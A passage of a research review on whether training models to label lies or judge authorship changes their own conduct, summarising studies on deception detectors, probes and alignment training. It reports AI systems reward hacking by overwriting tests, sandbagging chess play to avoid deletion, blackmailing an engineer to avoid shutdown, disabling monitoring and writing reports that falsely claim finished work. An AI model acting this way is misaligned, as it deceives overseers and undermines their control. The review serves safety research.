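After training with correct labels, a probe on the model's activations could still separate human and AI chats with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.84 before training. The model still had the information it needed, but it based its verdict on the wrong cues. Training mostly changed the activations at the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and hardly changed those at the positions of the text itself.

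This suggests one reason why training on verdicts might not change a model's writing. If the model reads a text as before and has only learned a new way to turn it into a verdict, the training may have little effect when nobody asks for a verdict. But Laubrock measured only judgments. Having the trained models write news articles would show whether the model that recognizes AI articles also writes articles that are harder to recognize.

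There is some reason to doubt that training a model to recognize a style would make it better at writing in that style. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages for Laubrock's study, some of them in imitation of particular students. When Laubrock later asked the two models to judge the messages, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The models could write in a style that they mostly failed to recognize as theirs, so a model may also be able to recognize a style without being able to write in it.

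### Models that output a score

A reward model trained in the usual way can't write, because a score layer has replaced the layer that chooses words. Suppose a model's internal state is 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The original output layer has about 614 million weights, one for each combination of a number and a token, while the score layer has only 4,096.

If a developer puts the original layer back, it receives internal states that the training has changed, and the loss didn't penalize changes that made those states less useful for predicting words. The restored model might write normally, badly, or in a way that reflects what the reward model learned to score highly. A simple test would be to compare its writing with the original model's.

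Another option is to keep both the word layer and the scoring layer throughout training. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scores images against an instruction and can also explain its scores in words. Both layers use the same internal representation. The model learns to score while also learning to reproduce 200,000 critiques written by GPT-5. This keeps the word layer in use, although the model only practices writing explanations of scores.

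Zhang and colleagues avoid a separate score layer by using the probability of "Yes" as the score. They argue that this keeps the model's ability to generate text intact, because the verdict is an ordinary token. Keeping the original output layer does let the model write, but Sun and Dredze's results show that it isn't enough to preserve the quality of the writing. Their models also gave labels as ordinary tokens, and still did much worse at writing.

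The extra term that Zhang and colleagues use to train the model on correct solutions offers more protection:

L = L(verdicts) + λ · L(correct solutions)

Both terms are ordinary SFT losses, and λ sets the weight of the second. If learning to give verdicts makes correct solutions less probable, the second term rises and training counteracts the change. Zhang and colleagues also hoped that each task would improve the other, since both depend on knowing what a correct solution looks like.

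Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine a reward model and a policy in one network in 2019 but failed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B in *URPO*. They turned preference pairs, problems with checkable answers and open-ended instructions into tasks that the model could answer in text. They then used GRPO to train it on all of them together, so the same model learned to write responses and to evaluate them.

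The combined model outscored a system that used a separate judge. It scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 42.24 for the two-model system, and averaged 35.66 on reasoning tests, compared with 32.66. It was also the better judge, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 83.55 for the separate judge.

Learning to judge doesn't have to make a model's writing worse, but the experiment doesn't show that practice at judging improved the writing. The combined model's judgments also improved during training, so it may have written better because it was getting better rewards. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues could freeze the finished model and use it as the judge for a fresh copy that trains only on writing. If the copy wrote just as well, the improvement would have come from the rewards.

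### Why some models keep their abilities and others lose them

One obvious difference between the studies is how much of the network the training could change. Martin and Roger used LoRA, in which the change to each weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 32, which they used, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix gets about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The added part can change the matrix's output in at most 32 independent directions out of 4,096. This limits how much training can disturb unrelated abilities. Their model kept its scores on general tests after training on 42,000 examples, while Sun and Dredze's lost most of its writing performance after 6,000.

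The comparison is imperfect, however. Sun and Dredze started with models that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and went through the data two or three times. They leave open whether training fewer parameters would change their conclusion. And LoRA didn't prevent overflowing or sticking in Martin and Roger's models.

The evidence for including other kinds of training data is better, because two of the studies compared versions of the same model trained with and without such data. Adding ordinary instructions reduced sticking, and training on both dialect tasks kept performance high on both. To make sure the model still learns from the verdicts when the other dataset is larger, a developer can train on the verdicts first or give them more weight. Martin and Roger found that multiplying the loss on each verdict by 125 helped.

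But other data can't correct a misleading cue. Laubrock's model misjudged chats even though its training included ten times as many ordinary conversations as authorship judgments, and every authorship label was correct. Accurate labels are not enough if the feature that predicts them in the training texts means something different in other texts.

Similar subject matter can help or hurt. Training Martin and Roger's model on cyber harm gave it 75% of the improvement on agent transcripts that training directly on such transcripts would have given, and less closely related subjects helped less. Adding cyber-harm examples still helped when they already had some agent transcripts, even at a ratio of fourteen to one. The question stayed roughly the same in these cases while the texts changed, whereas sticking occurred when the question changed and the texts did not.

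The retailer is in the second situation, because its model judges customer conversations in training and then has to take part in them. Mixing ordinary customer-service replies into the training would probably help the model keep its ability to reply. But the retailer would need to check those replies against the order records first, because the model would be trained to write them, and any false ones would give it direct practice at making false claims.

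## Whether learning about bad conduct changes conduct

A model that labels thousands of lies might learn up to three things about lying. It has to learn what a lie is to label one. It might also learn that models like itself lie, because the lies it reads come from an assistant doing the same job. And if the training data include reasons, it might learn why lying to a customer is wrong. Each of these could change how likely the model is to lie, though not necessarily in the same direction.

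The retailer's labels directly teach the model only what counts as a lie. But if its staff use equal numbers of honest and false replies in the training data, the model could also pick up the idea that assistants in its position often lie, even if the real model lies only 1% of the time. It gets no practice at writing lies, and it would learn little about why lying is wrong unless it trained on critiques that explained this.

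Most of the experiments below use articles, stories or advice to teach a model how AI systems behave or why some conduct is wrong. None of them trains a model to label a bad act and then counts how often the model commits it. But they do measure propensity, unlike the experiments on math and one-token training.

### Documents about a model that cheats

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations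 of it.

The researchers then trained several base models (models without any assistant training) on one collection or the other. Both collections use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so any difference in behavior between the two resulting models must come from what the documents claim about Claude and its training, not just from exposure to the topic.

They measured cheating with tasks that tempted the models to cut corners. One task asked for a persuasive technical review of a phone, and the model cheated if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The models could reason first in a scratchpad that, according to the prompt, no overseer would see. The table shows how often the largest model and a separate Haiku model cheated, and how often their scratchpads contained reasoning about how to maximize reward.

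| Model and measure | No documents | Documents saying Claude cheats | Documents saying Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two of the other models didn't fit this pattern. One didn't cheat more after training on the documents that say Claude cheats, and Hu and colleagues can't explain why. The smallest model didn't cheat any less after training on the documents that say Claude never cheats, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task anyway.

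Both collections made the model reason more about reward, even though one of them reduced cheating. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents in the "never cheats" collection that describe following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward. Documents that discourage a bad behavior can therefore make a model think more often about a related subject.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning that models like this one cheat. The documents about a cheating Claude also claim that cheating is the most efficient way to earn reward and that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. The model may have cheated more because it learned that cheating works. Training a model on documents that say cheating works but Claude never does it would help separate the two explanations.

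### What survived later training

Hu and colleagues next gave the Haiku models various kinds of assistant training. After RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the model trained on the "always cheats" documents tried to overwrite Python tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without documents. More realistic assistant training reduced these attempts to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception that the documents had caused, except under one version of RL, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

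Milder effects lasted longer. The "always cheats" documents still slightly increased ordinary cheating after every kind of assistant training, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The reduction in cheating from the "never cheats" documents lasted through RL but not SFT. Hu and colleagues suggest that SFT removes more of these effects because it trains the model on text from elsewhere, whereas RL reinforces text the model wrote itself.

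A model's conduct can also look normal while the documents affect how it learns. In a further experiment, the researchers first used SFT to reduce reasoning about reward to a low level in all the models. They then used RL in a setting that rewarded cheating as well as honest solutions. All the models began to cheat more, but those that had trained on the "always cheats" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The retailer could miss an effect that appears during later training if it tests its model only once, right after teaching the model to label lies.

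### Writing about AI in pretraining data

Pretraining data contain many descriptions, from fiction and safety research, of AI systems that deceive people or seek power. To test whether these descriptions affect a model's behavior, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026).

The researchers trained four models. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that describe an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave all four models scenarios with two possible actions, in which the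 bad action would usually help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals.

| Pretraining data | Bad action chosen, scenarios with matching documents | Bad action chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and just as well on scenarios the synthetic documents didn't cover. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to those scenarios. But the good examples also explain why the AI rejected the bad action, so they teach reasons as well as expectations about how AI behaves.

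The test also measures judgment more than conduct. Each question describes both actions, so a model can do well by recognizing which one a good assistant would choose. A good score doesn't show what the model would do if it had to think of the actions itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests that involve using tools over many steps.

Much of the benefit survived later training. After SFT and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After this training, even the model trained with bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behavior may make that behavior easier for later training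 to target.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either all good examples or all bad ones, and then trained it to reason about math and code. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

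On the two-choice questions, the good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though by less than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, both sets of documents usually led to similar behavior, and both versions did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on the bad examples scored higher than the one trained on the good examples. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps, their average scores did not differ significantly.

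OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good conduct during RL. If so, learning what bad conduct is matters more than learning how AI systems usually behave. That would be reassuring for the retailer, whose labels draw attention to lies without recommending them. But OpenAI proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and didn't compare these documents with equally long ones on an unrelated subject.

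### A model that approves of cheating

Researchers can also test whether changing a model's opinion of an act changes the effects of learning it. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment.

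Inoculation prompting can keep learning to cheat from making a model's other behavior worse. During training, the system prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but otherwise behaves about as well as a model that never learned to. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether training on synthetic documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then trained it with RL on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating.

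The documents made the model's statements about reward hacking more favorable, even in debates and under prompts designed to challenge them. The model also rated its own cheating more favorably when the researchers showed it examples. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. The score combined ten tests, including one of whether the model would blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

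The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that extra training on cheating doesn't explain the result. By the end of training, models in both groups cheated almost every time. At that rate GRPO has almost nothing left to reinforce, so starting earlier added little. They think the documents may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment enough to outweigh the approving message.

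Training on documents could shape the effects of RL when the documents introduced a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote another set, claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat during RL, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone. The difference may be that Llama already associated cheating with misalignment but not with consequentialism. This explanation is tentative because the study covers only one model and one RL environment.

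The retailer would be trying to teach its model to disapprove of lying, whereas training on these documents taught a model to approve of cheating. Even so, that model's changed opinion did not reliably predict its later conduct. If the retailer's model condemned every lie it read, we couldn't predict from that alone how it would behave after further training.

### Learning to recognize its own writing

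One set of experiments uses one-token recognition training and then measures conduct, though the model learns to recognize authorship, not misconduct. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, with one summary in each pair written by the model and the other by Claude. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own.

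The researchers first made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on unpopular opinions about art. Their misalignment score averages four measures: false answers to factual questions, harmful answers to open-ended ones, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a human colleague. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 after this fine-tuning. After they trained the misaligned model to recognize its own summaries, the score fell to between 0.05 and 0.08.

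But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, or general knowledge questions brought the score down to the same range. The recovery therefore did not require learning about authorship, and because general knowledge questions also worked, the new training does not have to be about conduct or advice. On Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition was the least effective of the four kinds of training.

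As a further control, Tagade and colleagues tested whether any harmless task would reduce misalignment by training misaligned versions of Qwen to count the words in summaries. This reduced misalignment caused by the art opinions and by risky financial advice but had no effect on misalignment caused by bad medical advice, so additional fine-tuning is not always enough.

The researchers suggest that the new task helps if it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. Training on bad medical advice had improved the model's word counting, so there was nothing to restore. This explanation fits the financial case less well, because word counting had declined only slightly but the recovery was large.

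Self-recognition training had an advantage only when it came before the harmful training. For GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four kinds of training that reduced misalignment on all four measures. Training on correct financial or medical advice, for example, led to more false answers than the harmful training alone. For each of the other two models, Qwen and Seed-OSS-36B, self-recognition gave the lowest average misalignment on two of the three harmful datasets. Training on correct advice first sometimes made Qwen worse. The four kinds of training used the same number of examples, so the advantage didn't come from more data, but it was modest and inconsistent.

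In the last control, the models trained on pairs of summaries in the same format but with random labels. This made Qwen and Seed more misaligned, whether they trained on the pairs before or after the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model trained this way, so the researchers couldn't score them. The benefit of self-recognition training therefore depended on correct labels rather than on reading pairs of summaries or practicing short answers.

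Random labels may do harm because about half of them are false, and training on false answers can cause emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that training on only 800 wrong answers to trivia questions made GPT-4.1 models broadly harmful. Tagade and colleagues argue for a more complex explanation, that random labels confuse the model about its identity. Training on random labels for some other task, such as choosing the longer of two summaries, would show whether confusion about authorship matters.

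These results suggest that one-token training can change how likely a model is to do things unrelated to the question it learned to answer. The retailer should therefore check that its labels are correct. If its staff mislabel many replies, they might worsen the model's other behavior as well as make the lie detector less accurate.

### Learning why an act is wrong

The strongest evidence that moral judgment can improve conduct comes from training that includes reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful action over three such tests, after different kinds of SFT.

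| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

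In the second and third rows, Claude resists the temptation in every training example, and the examples differ mainly in how much Claude says about its ethics. To get more of this discussion, Kutasov and colleagues generated examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed those instructions before training. The comparison suggests that demonstrating good conduct has much more effect when Claude also explains it. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 examples, so differences in the amount of data don't explain this.

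The advice data are less like the test. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude only advises them on what to do. Training on this advice still changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself and could take actions. It also gave the best overall result on a broader, automated check for misaligned behavior. Training on dilemmas close to the test had lowered the test score without a similar improvement on the broader check.

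Giving advice resembles writing a critique, since the model assesses someone else's options and explains its assessment, so the result is encouraging for the retailer. But the model was also learning to write thoughtful advice in its own voice, so the training covered more than recognition. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each reply while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful action was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

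The rewriting may have changed Claude's recommendations as well as its reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't train a model to label the users' options as right or wrong without explanation, which would be the closest comparison to the retailer's one-token training.

Documents can also teach a model reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on articles about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who behave well, some of which describe how the character reaches a decision. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution persisted after RL aimed at making the model harmless.

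Anthropic's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that documents made little lasting difference, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Anthropic used a detailed account of one character's values, while OpenAI used short scenarios about various AIs. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers in subjects such as math and code. No study has varied these features one at a time.

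*Model spec midtraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence that explanations affect what a model learns from examples. The researchers trained models on documents explaining why an assistant should behave in certain ways, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which explanation the documents gave. Anthropic's account of the study reports that models trained on the documents before fine-tuning showed less harmful agent behavior than models that were only fine-tuned, at every scale from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

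A model may learn these values as facts about a character without fully adopting them. After the constitutional training, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which took no harmful actions on their three tests, but those tests cover only a few situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

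### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If a model's judgment controlled its conduct, a badly behaved model would either fail to recognize bad conduct or approve of it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. All six versions became broadly harmful, but they described themselves in two ways.

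The versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice described themselves in ways that matched their conduct. Given one description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, they picked the misaligned one as closer to themselves at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned description every time, but across ten sampled replies to each of 350 questions, they gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

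The researchers also showed each model one of its own replies next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically rejecting its own harmful replies. It could tell harmful replies from harmless ones but still wrote harmful ones.

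In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that tracked harmful behavior and another that tracked how the model described itself. The two were nearly at right angles in every model, even those whose descriptions matched their behavior, so a change along one would barely affect the other. This suggests how training could change what a model says about itself without changing its behavior, or the reverse.

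Vaugrante and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, including the originals, how harmful a model was correlated at 0.79 with how harmful it rated itself, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misaligned GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated their own misalignment at 0.36 on average. Three of Weckauff and colleagues' models called themselves aligned when choosing between two extreme descriptions. On a similar scale, however, those three scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original Qwen's 0.04, so their scores partly reflected the change.

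Vaugrante and colleagues' retrained models also show that a model's self-description can differ widely from its conduct. Retraining the trivia models on correct answers lowered their self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, close to where it started, but lowered measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. A developer relying on the self-ratings alone would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The smaller models accounted for most of the remaining harm.

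Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems in everyday use assess fairly straightforward work reasonably well when a person tells them to review it critically. But when they do the work themselves, they sometimes write reports that convince reviewers they have finished when they haven't. When they set up their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes make the reviews less critical. These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled experiment, but the retailer could face the same problem. Its model might reliably label a false claim about a refund in someone else's conversation and still make that claim to its own customer.

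## What a model learns when it is trained to detect lies

The retailer's staff can check a reply against the order record, but the record doesn't show whether the model knew its reply was false, so they can't use it to tell a lie from a mistake. If the labels mix the two, a model trained on them may learn to spot errors instead of lies. What detection training teaches therefore depends on how well researchers can tell what a model believes.

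### Working out what a model believes

Researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, first in a neutral setting and then under pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for customer service. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a model receives a written policy and a customer's record and, with no customer present, has to decide whether the customer is entitled to, say, a refund to the original payment method. If it answers correctly, it then talks to a simulated customer under a private business objective that favors keeping the money but never mentions lying. If the model now denies that the customer is owed a refund, it probably hasn't misread the record.

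This method assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the context changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example where the belief may have changed. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

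Role-play causes a different problem, because an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise.

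Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much misleading behavior is simpler. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. One way to tell the difference is to change what the listener knows. If the retailer's model made the same false refund claims to customers who could obviously see the order record, that would suggest a habit more than a strategy.

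Even a deliberate false answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In one test, a user said that the right answer to a biology question would help them build a bioweapon, and asked for a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate. If only the letter were considered, this response would be labeled deceptive.

### Twelve settings and 200,000 examples

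Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings designed to make them lie. They wanted lies that the models had come up with themselves, because a detector trained on scripted lies might learn the wrong features. The settings included these kinds of lie:

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | A model that knows about a celebrity's conviction denies it while acting as the family's spokesperson |
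| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | A chess model chooses a worse move after reading that playing too well will get it deleted |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A model follows a star that marks the wrong answer, then gives an unrelated reason for its choice |
| Sycophancy | A model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion against its own stated belief |
| Role-play | A company spokesperson blames faulty packaging for a recall over possible contamination |

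How often the models lied depended mostly on the setting. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, but in less than about 32% of the sycophancy ones. Larger models generally lied less, but there were exceptions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lied 41.7% of the time overall, compared with 25.6% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers first labeled many of the examples with automatic signals, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user gave an opinion. But a model's answers also vary at random, sometimes toward the user's view, so the researchers had GPT-5 review the cases with full information about the correct answer and the setting. The review changed about 25% of the labels. For "self-sycophancy", in which a model favors claims presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

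GPT-5's labels are uncertain too. They matched a human annotator's on 60 to 100% of examples, depending on the category, but the annotator checked only five or ten examples in each.

### Asking a model whether it lied

Before any training, the researchers asked the models about their lies. The largest, Qwen3-235B, separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models scored close to chance.

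Models of every size did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that a third-person question gets around this. But some of the third-person advantage may come from the answer format. In the basic version, a model answering about itself had to reply with one letter, whereas a model answering in the third person could write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100. A second pair of prompts let the model reason in both cases, but still asked for a letter in one and a score in the other.

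The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to give a one-letter verdict, using about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, for each set of lie types. This raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On new types, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap between familiar and new types.

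How well detection carried over from one kind of lie to another depended on how similar the lies looked. Training on one form of sycophancy helped detect other forms. Training on lies in which a model denied being able to handle ASCII text helped detect sandbagging in chess, where the model also hides an ability. But training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognized sandbagging.

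These results come from Gemma models that were initially poor at detecting lies. The researchers also fine-tuned larger models such as Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because Qwen3-235B had little room to improve. If the retailer's model is as good at detecting lies as Qwen3-235B, detection training may teach it little new about lies.

### Three explanations for the failure

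Hopkins and colleagues offer three reasons why the detectors didn't generalize. One is that a model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In the star example, the star may determine the model's choice while the explanation comes from the question's content. If these two processes don't share information, the model isn't hiding the star's influence, and training on "Did you lie?" can't teach it to report that influence.

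The third-person advantage fits this explanation, since an outside judge doesn't need to introspect, but the difference in answer formats weakens that evidence. The explanation also fits factual lies less well, since the model has already stated the truth in a neutral setting. Researchers could test it more directly by asking two equally capable models about the same lies, when only one of the models had told them. If that model did no better than the other, it would probably be judging from the transcript, as an outside judge would.

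Another possibility is that many of the labeled lies were reflexes. An unsure model might change its answer because of how the user phrased the question, without aiming to mislead them. The unstable self-sycophancy labels support this. But unreliable labels can't be the whole problem. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on nine of the ten sandbagging examples, yet detectors trained on other kinds of lies were worst at recognizing sandbagging. Sandbagging could still be a reflex, since models that have learned to refuse harmful requests sometimes deny abilities they clearly have. Changing what the listener knows, as described above, would help test whether it is.

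The last explanation is that the pressure changed the model's beliefs, so some of the "lies" were sincere. Hopkins and colleagues took their factual and role-play scenarios from MASK. Smith and colleagues also studied MASK, and when they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the MASK character and gave its real identity. That looks more like playing a part than a change of belief.

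However, Gemma may have been more likely than Gemini to treat the MASK scenarios as real. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts looked like ones they would see in real use. All except Gemma judged most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

Under all three explanations, a detector could succeed on familiar lies by learning what each setting looks like. The published examples suggest this could be easy. The honest chess model is told only that it is a strong player, while the lying one is also told that it will be deleted if its rating goes above 1200. A detector could learn to recognize the threat and ignore the move. The researchers could check for this by training a detector on the prompts alone. If AUROC stayed near 0.95, the original detector may have learned only to recognize the situations in which models lie.

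### Detectors on models trained to lie

A detector that reads a model's internal activity might find something that all lies have in common, even if the text doesn't reveal it. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on activations and two other detectors, none of which changes the model that tells the lies. The experiment therefore shows what information is available in a lying model, but not how training that model to detect lies would change it.

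They first used system prompts to make 31 open models (2 billion to 1 trillion parameters) lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between model capability and detector accuracy.

They then used fine-tuning to build 13 models that lie. One assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To verify the belief, the researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentioned it. They also tested for it indirectly, for instance by asking for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. On such questions, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B 60% of the time.

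The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
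| Probe on activations during the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Poor thresholds explain part of the drop. The first probe still ranked the trained liars' replies fairly well, but its cutoff, set using ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favored this detector because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

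To find out whether fine-tuning had hidden the lies, the researchers gave ordinary Qwen models the same gender secret in a prompt. The first probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did badly on these models, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from fine-tuning or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened the signal that this probe relied on.

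Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no single internal mechanism behind all lies. These results are consistent with that, although better detectors might still reveal one. If there isn't one, a model trained to detect several kinds of lie may learn separate cues for each kind instead of a general concept of deception.

### What the cues could teach a liar

A model that has learned only cues specific to particular settings has gained little general knowledge it could use to deceive. It may still have learned something useful for deceiving in those settings if the speaker can control the cues.

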